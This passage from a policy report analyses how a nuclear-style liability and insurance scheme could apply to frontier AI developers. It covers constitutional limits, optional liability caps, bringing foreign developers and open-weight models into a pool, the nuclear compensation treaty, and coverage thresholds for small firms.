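Congress could very probably do both. In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court treated the nuclear liability cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. It found that the cap was a rational way to draw private companies into nuclear power, and added that nobody has a permanent right to the existing rules of tort law.

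The justices didn't decide whether the Constitution requires a substitute for the lawsuits that a cap restricts, because they found that Price-Anderson already provided a reasonable one through an assured fund, easier claims and Congress's commitment to act if damages exceeded the limit. An AI cap backed by a comparable fund would be fairly safe from challenge. A cap with no insurance or pool would raise the question that *Duke Power* left open. Congress would also need a different justification from the one it used in 1957, since AI developers have entered the industry without a cap.

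The best-known limit on insurance mandates comes from *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), which reviewed the law requiring most Americans to have health insurance. Five justices concluded that Congress's power over interstate commerce doesn't let it make people buy a product just because they have chosen not to, though the Court upheld the penalty for going uninsured as a tax. Frontier developers are in a different position because they have chosen to train and sell models, and Congress already requires insurance from companies that choose to run reactors or airlines.

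Making developers pay for one another's accidents requires more careful drafting. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court barred a law from charging a company for retired coal miners' health care almost three decades after the company left the coal business, though no majority agreed on the reason. A pool that covered only future accidents and capped each member's share in advance would avoid most of this problem. A developer that had stopped training models before the law passed would have a better argument for refusing to pay.

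A president would have much less room to act alone. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, calls the White House's October order to disclose AI incidents the closest the administration had come to a mandate. Similar pressure might get developers to join an "optional" pool. But a president couldn't cap their liability without authority from Congress, because a cap would take away victims' rights under state tort law.

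### Compulsory insurance with an optional cap

Congress could make part of the scheme compulsory and let developers choose whether to take the rest. The terrorism program already works like this. Most businesses can decline the coverage, but state laws require workers' compensation policies to include it, so take-up for those policies is 100%. Nuclear law has also combined the two, requiring coverage for reactors and letting officials decide whether to require it for most other licenses. In 1988, however, Congress made indemnity automatic for the Department of Energy's contractors.

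For AI, Congress could require every frontier developer to carry $2 billion of insurance and offer a $5 billion liability cap to those that accepted extra safety conditions. The conditions might include government testing before release and stronger protection against theft of the model. A developer that declined them would still need the insurance and would face unlimited liability.

The developers that most need the conditions might not accept them. Suppose the conditions cost $20 million a year, and each developer has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $40 billion disaster. The value of the cap depends on how much a developer could pay without it, counting its insurance:

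| Most the developer could pay | What the cap saves it in a disaster | Value of the cap per year | Accepts the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $35 billion | $35 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | $15 billion | $15 million | No |
| $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Only the richest developer would accept the cap and its conditions. A very safe developer might also see little value in the cap. If its chance of causing the disaster was 1 in 10,000, the cap would be worth at most $3.5 million a year. It might accept anyway if it already did most of what the conditions required, because meeting the rest would cost it very little.

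Congress should therefore attach the most important safety conditions to the compulsory insurance and use the liability cap to reward developers that go further. It could also charge developers that want the cap a fee, paid into a fund for victims, to restore some of the compensation victims would lose under the cap.

The reward has to be narrow enough that developers still have reason to guard against dangers the conditions don't mention. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met standards set by an accredited private organization. Weil objects in AI Frontiers that such a shield would encourage developers to do only what earns it, rather than reduce risk more broadly. A cap has less of this effect, because the developer still owes damages up to the limit. Congress could also withdraw the cap after gross negligence or a serious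 safety violation, as it does for oil tankers.

Trout would use compulsion as a fallback, letting developers try to form a mutual insurer first and imposing a mandate only if that failed. Existing law gives insurers considerable protection from federal antitrust suits, though the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a competitor. For the threat of a mandate to work, Congress would have to write it into the statute with a date and an amount. For example, the mandate could take effect in two years unless every frontier developer had joined a mutual able to pay at least $2 billion for one accident. If even one developer stayed out, the mandate would apply to all of them, so the others would have a reason to persuade it to join.

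## How could foreign developers be brought in?

Congress could require every developer that sells to Americans to join a liability scheme, wherever the developer is based. Enforcing that would be harder than it is for reactors, because a foreign AI developer may have no facilities or assets in the United States for officials to shut down or seize. A reactor that needs an American license is in the United States, so officials can shut it down or take a lien on it even if its owner is based overseas.

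### Foreign owners of American reactors

Nuclear law used to avoid most of this problem by barring foreign operators from holding licenses. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license a reactor if it knows, or has reason to believe, that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant. K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026) recounts how this rule ended a plan for more reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. After the American partner pulled out, the French utility EDF was the only applicant left, and it couldn't hold the license alone.

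The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 loosened the rule for owners from India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Turkey, also an OECD member, was excluded because its defense procurement agency was under American sanctions when the act became law. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), the Commission must still find that a license wouldn't harm national security or public health and safety. In June the Commission confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the new rule would take effect on July 7.

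The old restriction still applies to plants that make plutonium or reprocess spent fuel. The law firm Pillsbury says the Commission also hasn't decided how it will treat a reactor whose investors include one from a country not on the list.

Price-Anderson applies the same terms to foreign and American reactor owners because insurance is a condition of the license. If the French utility EDF ran a large reactor in Maryland today, it would owe the industry's compensation pool as much as any American operator.

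Congress could put a similar ownership test into an AI license, but it would achieve much less. A company can't build a reactor without a license, but a foreign developer refused an AI license can still train its model at home, and Americans may still be able to use it. If the scheme excluded distrusted companies, it would also collect nothing from the developers whose money victims would find hardest to reach.

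### Accidents outside the United States

The U.S. Code normally defines a nuclear incident as an event inside the United States that causes harm "within or outside the United States". Price-Anderson would therefore cover Canadians' claims if a reactor in New York State leaked radiation into Ontario, but not New Yorkers' claims if a reactor in Ontario leaked radiation into New York.

There are exceptions. The NRC's indemnity can cover licensed nuclear material on the high seas when one licensee is shipping it to another. The Department of Energy's indemnity covers its contractors' work anywhere in the world, but the government pays at most $2 billion for an accident abroad, compared with $16.6 billion for one in the United States. Congress raised the foreign limit in 2024, from $500 million. It also stopped requiring that the nuclear material belong to the United States, so a contractor that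 helps a foreign government secure its own uranium can now be covered.

The indemnity also covers fewer people abroad. At home, it would protect even the airline in the Senate's example of a plane that hits a reactor. Abroad, it protects only the contractor and those liable because of their work under the contract, a related project or a subcontract. It would cover a company that supplied a pump to a subcontractor, but not the airline unless the airline was working on the project.

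An AI scheme would need a different test of location, because a model's developer, servers, user and victim may be in four different countries. Suppose a model running on servers in Ireland shuts down a hospital in Ohio. If Congress copied the nuclear definition, an insurer could argue that the accident happened in Ireland and refuse to pay. A scheme meant to protect Americans should depend on where the harm occurs. The law would then cover foreign developers, though it would be harder to make them pay.

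### The nuclear treaty and its shared fund

Countries that run reactors have an agreement for accidents that cross borders, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. Governments adopted it in 1997 at a conference convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it didn't take effect until 2015, after Japan ratified it. By early 2018 it had ten members, including the United States, Canada, India and Japan.

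The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (IAEA, 1998) gives jurisdiction only to the courts of the member country where the accident happens. If a Canadian reactor harmed people in New York, they would have to sue in Canada. In return, they could enforce a final Canadian judgment against the operator's property in any other member country without arguing the case again. A court there could refuse to enforce it only for fraud, an unfair hearing, or a conflict with its country's public policy or basic standards of justice.

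If nobody can determine where a nuclear accident happened, the case goes to the courts of the country where the installation is. That rule would work poorly for AI, because many AI accidents would have no obvious location, and Americans harmed by a Chinese model could have to sue in China. Letting victims sue where they were harmed would be better for them, but one accident could then lead to lawsuits in dozens of countries, and their courts would need a way to divide the developer's money.

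The Convention also has a shared fund. Each member must first make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) available for an accident at one of its own installations. An SDR is a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund, and 300 million of them are worth roughly $400 million. If claims exceed that layer, all the members contribute public money. Let *c* be a country's reactor capacity in megawatts of heat and *u* its assessed share of the United Nations budget, with *C* and *U* the totals for all members. The country's contribution in SDRs is

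*300c + 0.1 × 300C × (u ÷ U)*

Suppose a country has 30,000 of the members' 600,000 megawatts of reactor capacity and pays a tenth of their combined United Nations assessments. It would owe 9 million SDRs for its reactors and 1.8 million for its ability to pay. The fund would total about 198 million SDRs, roughly nine-tenths of it based on reactor capacity. A separate cap limits what one country owes for an accident in another. Half of the fund is normally reserved for victims outside the country where the reactor is located, which gives neighboring countries a reason to join.

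Countries without reactors have been reluctant to pay for other countries' nuclear accidents. On January 13, 2026, members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation agreed on a change that would exempt all countries without reactors from contributing. At present, only those on the lowest United Nations assessment are exempt. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) shows that the change takes effect only when every member has ratified it. An AI treaty would face the same reluctance to contribute, because most countries have no frontier developer, even though a model could harm their people.

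The United States joined without giving up economic channeling. The Convention normally requires a country to make only the operator liable. One clause accepts a different national law if, on January 1, 1995, it already did the following:

- imposed strict liability for accidents with substantial damage off the site
- indemnified anyone other than the operator who was legally liable
- made at least 1 billion SDRs available for a power plant accident.

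The clause doesn't name the United States, but it fits Price-Anderson closely. Neighbors of an American reactor can therefore sue a valve manufacturer. The 1995 date also keeps other countries from switching to the American system. Governments could write a similar clause for AI. They would agree on courts and compensation but let each country decide whom victims may sue.

### The unfinished charge on American suppliers

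Congress decided in 2007 that American nuclear suppliers should fund the country's contribution when an accident abroad falls outside Price-Anderson. The U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* explains that federal taxpayers shouldn't take on the liability risks of foreign installations. The treaty benefits suppliers by protecting them from unpredictable lawsuits in other member countries.

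The Department of Energy's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014) proposed a pool that suppliers would pay into after an accident. One of its two proposed formulas would charge a company according to the risk of the goods or services it exported, and the other according to the risk of the part of the nuclear industry that bought them.

Suppliers disliked much of the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018), they couldn't predict what they would owe, and they doubted the department's estimates of how many companies the rule would cover. They also wanted a cap on each company's payment. The department pointed out that capping one supplier's payment would raise the others', because together they must repay the full American contribution.

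The department told Congress in 2018 that it could finish the rule without a change in the law, but in February 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the formula as under development. Congress had named a group of payers without first setting up a reliable list of them. A registry of exporters would have removed at least that part of the dispute, though it wouldn't have settled how to compare the risk of a valve with the risk of an engineer's advice.

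### A foreign developer with an American office

Suppose a developer in Paris sells its model to American companies through a subsidiary in New York, and the model causes $900 million of damage in Ohio. Victims could sue the subsidiary, but it may have few assets, and a parent isn't normally responsible for its subsidiary's debts. Victims could probably also sue the parent itself in Ohio if it had deliberately sold the model there, because American courts generally accept claims that relate to business a foreign company chose to do in their state.

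This developer would be the easiest to bring into a pool. Congress could define the parent as the covered developer and forbid the subsidiary to sell the model until the parent had insured itself and guaranteed its pool payments. If the parent ignored the law, officials could stop the sales and go after the subsidiary's bank accounts and the money its customers owed it. That should be enough to collect an unpaid premium, but it probably wouldn't cover a $3 billion share of another developer's disaster, so the pool would need security beforehand.

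### A foreign developer that sells only online

Suppose a developer in Singapore sells subscriptions to Americans through a website but has no office, staff or servers in the United States. Those sales give victims a decent argument that an American court can hear their claim, but the Supreme Court has not decided how far online business alone exposes a company to lawsuits in a state.

Congress could help victims sue foreign developers by passing a law that treats certain conduct as consent to be sued in federal court. The Supreme Court upheld a law of this kind in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). But it relied partly on the government's role in foreign policy and in protecting Americans from terrorism, so it might not uphold a similar law for AI developers.

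The victims could win the case and still get nothing. The United States has no general treaty that makes other countries enforce its courts' judgments, so the victims might have to start again in Singapore. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the reverse situation, in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He didn't sue, but it was unclear which country's courts would have heard the case and which country's law would have applied.

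A foreign developer would pay into a liability pool only if it valued its American customers more than the money. If it ignored the law, officials would have to act through American companies, such as the app stores that distribute its product and the banks that process its payments.

### A foreign model that an American company runs

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of some models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose an American software company downloads one of these models, runs it on its own computers and sells it to hospitals as a diagnostic tool. Patients harmed by the tool could sue the software company. Their claim against the Chinese developer would be much weaker, because the developer posted the weights for the whole world to download and might never have dealt with anyone in the United States.

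Tran gives a similar example in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. The local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. American officials who want Chinese developers to pay for harm in Ohio should expect other governments to ask the same of Meta.

Congress would have almost no way to make the Chinese developer join a pool. The developer may earn nothing from the American company, so it might lose nothing if officials cut off its American sales. If it ignored the law, the downloaded copies would keep working.

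Realistically, an American company would pay for insuring a foreign model. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release in January 2025. Congress could treat the first company to offer a foreign frontier model to the American public as the model's developer, and require that company to insure the model. Companies that download a model for their own use would be harder to find, and many small ones couldn't afford the insurance a frontier model would require.

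### An American address for lawsuits

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), the product liability bill from Durbin and Hawley, would make foreign developers name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Before offering a product to Americans, a developer would have to send the attorney general the agent's name and address, with the agent's written acceptance. The developer would have 15 days to report any change. The attorney general would publish a registry of the agents.

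This would save victims time, because serving papers on a company overseas can take months. But the agent wouldn't owe them anything. The bill doesn't require a foreign developer to buy insurance, leave a deposit or show that it could pay a judgment.

The bill's enforcement terms are also weak. A developer that didn't name an agent couldn't lawfully deploy its products in the United States, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop the deployment. The bill's civil penalties apply only to other violations. A company with no American office could ignore the court order as easily as the requirement to name an agent.

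The registry would also be too broad for a catastrophe pool. The bill covers nearly any software that uses algorithms to make predictions or recommendations, with no minimum size, so the foreign maker of a photo-editing app might have to register alongside a frontier developer. This breadth isn't a flaw in a general product liability law, which is what the sponsors were writing. BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. A draft on Marsha Blackburn's U.S. Senate website has sections with the same headings.

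Congress could also make registration count as consent to be sued in American courts. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to require such consent from an out-of-state company that registered to do business there. A foreign developer that consented this way would have a hard time arguing that an American court had no power over it, though it could still keep its money abroad.

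### Europe's authorized representatives

The European Union's AI Act requires more of a foreign developer's local contact. Since August 2025, a developer outside the EU has had to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before putting a new general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must check that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keep copies for ten years and answer questions from the EU's AI Office. A representative that believes the developer is breaking its obligations must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open models don't need a representative unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

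The representative gives regulators someone to question, but the AI Act doesn't make it compensate victims. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people harmed by a defective product from a manufacturer outside the EU can claim against its importer or authorized representative. The directive covers software and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. A representative that could owe damages has a strong reason to insist that the developer insure them both.

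Congress could follow the European directive and make the representative share the developer's liability, at least up to the amount of insurance the scheme required. Few people would take the job without insurance, so a developer's ability to find a representative would be some evidence that it could pay.

### Deposits and market access

A deposit deals with the collection problem because the money is already in the United States when the accident happens. American states have used this method with foreign reinsurers. For many years, they gave an American insurer full credit for foreign reinsurance only if the reinsurer had posted collateral for everything it owed. Later US agreements with the EU and Britain ended the collateral requirement for financially strong reinsurers based there.

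At a fee of 1%, a $500 million letter of credit would cost a developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion of American sales, and 10% for one with $50 million of American sales. The smaller company might well leave the American market. A deposit based on American revenue would be easier for small companies to afford, but a model with few American customers could still cause a very large accident.

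A foreign developer has a reason to pay if it would otherwise lose access to the American market. The oil-spill certificates work this way, since a foreign tanker can't use American ports without one. An online service doesn't pass through a port, so Congress would need to place duties on the companies that connect the developer to its users. It did so for TikTok in 2024, when it barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing it. A liability scheme that relied on a similar ban would work only if officials were willing to anger many users.

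### Making the American user answer

The AI LEAD Act also allows the company that deployed a model to be held liable to the same extent as the developer if a court has no jurisdiction over the developer or the developer is insolvent. The deployer can be dismissed from the case if the developer is present and able to pay.

Of these tools, only this one works well for published weights, because it doesn't depend on the foreign developer's cooperation. It also gives American companies a reason to ask where a model comes from and who insures it. The rule treats an insolvent developer in California the same as an unreachable one in China, which makes it easier to defend as fair trade policy.

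But the deployer may be a poor substitute in court. It would have to defend design choices it didn't make, perhaps without records of how the developer trained the model. The bill lets the deployer recover its losses from the developer, but that right is worth little if nobody can reach the developer. The definition of a deployer also includes someone who uses a model for personal purposes, so a student running a foreign model on a laptop could in theory stand in for its developer.

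Deployers can be judgment-proof as well. Suppose an American company with $200 million in assets saves $1 million a year by using a foreign model that has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only its $200 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. That is less than it saves, so it will keep using the model. Deployer liability would change that decision only if deployers also had to carry insurance.

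| Tool | Developer with a US office | Developer that sells only online | Foreign weights run by a US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agent for legal papers | Adds little | Speeds up a lawsuit | Little use |
| Representative who shares liability | Useful | Useful if the developer appoints one | Unlikely that it would |
| Deposit | Strong | Strong if the developer wants US customers | Unlikely that it would pay |
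| Limits on market access | Strong | Depends on app stores and banks | Weak once people have copies |
| Liability for the US deployer | Useful as a backup | Useful for business customers | Strong if the deployer is insured |

### Would American developers pay for their foreign rivals?

American developers could object that a scheme would raise their costs while uncovered foreign rivals paid nothing. This objection is stronger for developers with less revenue. At the top of Trout's price range, a $300 million policy plus a letter of credit for a $3 billion pool share would cost about $60 million a year. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would pay 0.6% of it, and few customers would change models over a price difference that small, especially if they became liable for the cheaper model's accidents. The objection is a good one for a developer with $500 million of revenue, which would pay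 12%.

Customers can already download foreign models with published weights for free, so raising the price of an American model by a few percent probably wouldn't change which one they choose. The greater risk is that an American developer near the threshold would start building on foreign weights to avoid counting as a developer. Congress could prevent that by applying the same insurance rule to any company that offers a frontier model to the public, whether or not it trained the model.

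If the pool covered harm in other countries, American developers competing there would also bear a cost that local rivals might not. Nuclear suppliers made this argument against the 2007 law, saying that the charge discouraged exports and that other members of the Convention didn't impose one. The Department of Energy wasn't persuaded to recommend a change, but its report doesn't estimate lost sales, so the dispute is little evidence either way. Congress could avoid the problem at first by limiting the AI pool to harm in the United States.

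Whether the complaint about subsidies holds depends on how Congress writes the coverage. A pool that paid only for its members' accidents would spend nothing on a foreign developer that hadn't joined, though that developer's victims would have to seek compensation elsewhere. Omnibus coverage could create a subsidy. Suppose a cloud company takes out an omnibus policy for a Chinese model that it offers to customers. The Chinese developer would then have American insurance and the protection of any liability cap without paying for either. Congress could prevent this with wording like that in the nuclear indemnity for accidents abroad, which protects only people connected to the contract. An AI scheme could limit omnibus coverage to developers that had registered and paid.

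## What would happen to firms below the coverage threshold?

Nuclear law puts most small operators under a lighter version of the scheme. They buy less insurance and owe nothing to the industry pool, and the government covers their larger losses. Congress could do something similar for small AI companies, but a company's size would be a less reliable guide to risk than a reactor's, because a small company can download a very capable model and quickly improve it.

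### Small reactors carry less insurance

Only reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity belong to the pool. According to the Congressional Research Service, every commercial reactor now running in the United States is that large, but smaller ones are planned. The reactor X-energy designed for a plant at Seadrift, Texas, would produce 80 megawatts, and the plant's owner applied for a construction permit in March 2025.

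For most reactors below 100 megawatts, the eCFR (2026) sets the required insurance with a formula. If *H* is the reactor's maximum heat output in kilowatts and *P* is a population factor between 1 and 2, the operator needs

*$185 × H × P*

The operator rounds the result up to the next $100,000. The requirement is never less than $4.5 million or more than $74 million.

To find *P*, the operator draws a circle around the reactor, with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the heat output in megawatts. It divides the population of each town or district in the circle by the square of its distance from the reactor, then adds the results. *P* is 1 if the total is 1,000 or less, and 2 if the total is above 9,000.

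Suppose a reactor produces 100 megawatts of heat, so the circle has a radius of 10 miles. A town of 20,000 people two miles away adds 5,000 to the total, and a town of 50,000 people five miles away adds 2,000. The total of 7,000 gives a factor of 1.6, so the operator needs $29.6 million of insurance. In an empty desert, the same reactor would need $18.5 million.

The formula still lets operators use the 1950 census. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) had the same $185 rate and upper and lower limits, so inflation has been reducing the requirement's real value for at least 15 years. But Congress required large reactors' maximum payments to the pool to be adjusted for inflation every five years.

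The federal government indemnifies a small reactor's operator for damages beyond its insurance, up to $500 million. An operator with $74 million of insurance gets up to $486 million of indemnity, which brings the total to $560 million, and nobody owes damages above that. The reactor in the example has $29.6 million of insurance, so even with the full $500 million of indemnity, its total would be $529.6 million.

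Victims of an accident at a small reactor would therefore have about one-thirtieth as much money available as victims of an accident at a large one, and taxpayers would supply most of that smaller amount. That may be reasonable for a very small reactor, but a 99-megawatt reactor isn't 30 times safer than a 101-megawatt one.

The gap matters most for plants with several reactors:

| Plant | Total electricity | Required insurance | Most it could owe the pool for one accident |
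|---|---|---|---|
| Six 77-megawatt reactors | 462 megawatts | Up to $74 million | Nothing |
| One 345-megawatt reactor | 345 megawatts | $500 million | $165.9 million |
| Six 120-megawatt reactors | 720 megawatts | $500 million | $165.9 million |
| Two 340-megawatt reactors | 680 megawatts | $500 million | $331.8 million |

The first row shows a design by NuScale that would put all six reactors in a single pool of water. The plant would generate more electricity than TerraPower's planned 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming but need less than a sixth of the insurance. The NRC considers each reactor's size separately, then requires only the highest amount any one of them would need.

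The six 120-megawatt reactors benefit from the 2005 exception that counts a group of modular reactors as one. The Congressional Research Service calculates that they could owe $995.6 million without it. The exception applies only to reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts, so it can reduce what a group pays into the pool but can't bring in a group of smaller reactors. Holtec's two planned 340-megawatt reactors in Michigan are slightly too large for the exception, so they would count as two.

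### Universities and fuel stores

A nonprofit university that runs a reactor for educational purposes doesn't have to buy insurance, because Part 140's requirements exclude it. Under section 2210(k) of title 42, the government covers damages above $250,000, up to $500 million.

The Congressional Research Service lists a planned University of Illinois reactor that would produce 45 megawatts of heat. A company running an identical reactor, with the same danger to neighbors, would need at least $8.4 million of insurance. The university might need none if the NRC found that its license was for educational activities.

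An AI scheme that exempted universities would have the same weakness, because a university's model can do as much harm as a company's. New York's original RAISE Act had a narrow exemption for academic institutions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Few universities can afford a training run above 10^26 operations, so such an exemption would matter mainly if computing became much cheaper.

Some facilities that store used reactor fuel get much less protection than universities do. Storage at a reactor site can come under the reactor's coverage. But a separately licensed facility elsewhere seems to have no Price-Anderson coverage, because Part 140 requires financial protection only from reactors and plutonium plants. Its owner would have no federal indemnity or liability cap, and would be liable for an accident under ordinary tort law.

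### A lighter rule for microreactors

In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was studying higher coverage for reactors below 100 megawatts. Fifteen months later, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed a new licensing route, known as Part 57, that could mean lower coverage for some of these reactors. The two ideas are compatible, because a plant like NuScale's could be seriously underinsured while a reactor the size of a shipping container has more insurance than it needs.

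Part 57 would keep these reactors in the Price-Anderson scheme. When a company applied for a license, the NRC could use its existing discretion over small reactors to reduce the required insurance. It could also reduce the fee for federal indemnity. Victims would have almost as much money available as before, but the government would start paying at a lower level of damage.

Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described the route as meant for reactors of 100 megawatts or less. The proposed entry tests instead limit how much nuclear material the reactor can contain and limit the radiation dose an accident could cause at the edge of the site to 1 rem. Several companies and other commenters asked the NRC to drop the material limit and rely on the dose limit.

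Lawmakers face a similar choice over AI. They could base the threshold on computing power, which is easy to check, or on predicted harm, which is closer to what people care about. AI evaluators lack the decades of experience that nuclear engineers have in making such predictions.

An executive order required the NRC to finish Part 57 by November 23, 2026, and the NRC seems to have missed that date. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order. The existing formula applies until Part 57 is final.

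### Which AI companies count as large

Most AI thresholds are based on either the computing power used to train a model or its developer's revenue. California's SB 53 uses both. Its computing threshold is 10^26 operations and applies as soon as a company starts training. Its revenue threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

Lawmakers responded to opposition to SB 53 by raising its revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the computing threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

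Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act based coverage on how much a developer spent on computing, and also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). The amendments replaced both tests with California's. Governor Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

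| Test | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Future of Life Institute's bill | How much computing went into training |
| More than 10^25 operations | The EU's AI Act, which presumes that such a model poses systemic risk | The same, at a tenth of the level |
| More than $500 million of revenue, with affiliates | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Roughly, whether the company can afford to comply |
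| More than $100 million spent on computing in total | The original RAISE Act | How much the developer invested |
| At least $5 million spent on distilling a frontier model | The original RAISE Act | An attempt to copy a frontier model's abilities |
| Capable of causing catastrophic harm | The Future of Life Institute's bill, alongside 10^26 operations | The danger itself |

A revenue test suits disclosure rules, because a company with little revenue may struggle to pay for audits and reports. It suits liability less well, because a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, even though it could train a frontier model and afford insurance. A fast-growing company would also remain exempt until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

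It also isn't always clear whose computing counts. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* says the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. On that reading, a start-up that slightly modified a model already above 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. An American liability law would need a similar rule to make clear how many companies it covered.

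### Why the thresholds go out of date

Cheaper chips bring more companies over a computing threshold. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of computing falls by three-quarters, the same run costs about $35 million. The threshold would then cover smaller companies that can now pay for the run, even though the run is no more dangerous.

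Better training methods let firms build more capable models while staying below the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. A computing-power threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, saves even more. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and also trained smaller models on R1's answers. According to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, one of these scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition. The same small model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it to reason by trial and error, without R1's answers.

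An experiment from the same month combined distillation with two other cheap ways of improving a model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues started with an open model that scored 26.7% on that competition. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score to 50.0%. They then made it keep working when it would otherwise have stopped, which raised its score to 56.7% without further training.

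Sixteen of those chips can do at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in 26 minutes, one four-millionth of California's threshold. The original model had already used far more computing than that, and a mathematics score doesn't measure danger. But the experiment shows that a company with a few hundred dollars can substantially change what a model can do, and that no law based on training runs would cover the last step.

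New York's original distillation test would have covered some of these companies, but only if they spent at least $5 million. Trout's "effective compute" would adjust for better training methods that every developer uses, but it applies the same efficiency factor to every developer, so it couldn't account for a company that had distilled a rival's model.

Somebody also has to keep the threshold up to date. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers removed that power and instead told the state's technology department to recommend changes, which the legislature can ignore. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, with more due every year after that.

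Giving an agency the power to adjust the threshold might not be enough, judging by how the NRC has left its rate of $185 per kilowatt unchanged. Automatic adjustment has worked better for the nuclear pool. An AI law could similarly set a starting threshold and a yearly change that takes effect unless the agency gives reasons for a different one.

### How many companies should share $15 billion?

A lower threshold brings more companies into the pool, so each owes less. If *n* companies share a pool of $15 billion equally, each owes

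*$15 billion ÷ n*

With six developers, that is $2.5 billion each. With 20, it is $750 million each, which looks much more manageable.

However, the extra 14 developers would be smaller than the first six. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $750 million payment would equal a year and a half of sales. The nuclear scheme spreads payments by capping each year's collection at about 16% of the total. On the same terms, the company would owe about $117 million a year, or 23% of its revenue. If it couldn't pay, the pool would be short of money when victims needed it.

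Congress could divide the bill by revenue instead. Suppose six developers have $50 billion of revenue each and 14 have $1 billion each:

| | Equal shares | Shares based on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six large developers | $750 million | $2.39 billion |
| Each of the 14 smaller developers | $750 million | $48 million |
| All 14 smaller developers together | $10.5 billion | $669 million |

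The smaller developers could probably pay $48 million each, but together they would supply less than 5% of the pool. The large developers would each owe $2.39 billion, slightly less than the $2.5 billion they would owe if the smaller developers didn't contribute.

Extending the pool to smaller companies is therefore a poor way to raise money. If every company owed an equal share, the total owed would be large, but the smaller companies might not be able to pay. Shares based on revenue would raise little from them. There may be other reasons to include small developers, such as making sure that an insurer reviews what they are doing, but Congress could require that review without making them pay for other companies' disasters.

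### A start-up that adapts an open model

Suppose an American developer in the scheme publishes a frontier model. A start-up with $20 million in assets downloads it, fine-tunes it on the manuals of water treatment plants, and sells it to cities as a system for controlling chemical doses. The fine-tuning introduces a fault that makes the system add far too much of one chemical in several cities at once, causing $2 billion in damage.

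Suppose also that the chance of this happening was 1 in 1,000 each year, and that a $200,000 safeguard would have halved it. The safeguard would have prevented an average of $1 million in damage a year, so it was well worth buying. Whether anyone would have bought it depends on who would have had to pay for the accident.

Under ordinary tort law, the cities' residents could sue the start-up, but paying out its $20 million would bankrupt it. They could also sue the developer, which has far more money. To win, they would probably have to show that the developer was careless in publishing the model or that the model was defective, and the developer would blame the start-up's changes. The start-up had little financial reason to install the safeguard, which would have saved it only $10,000 a year.

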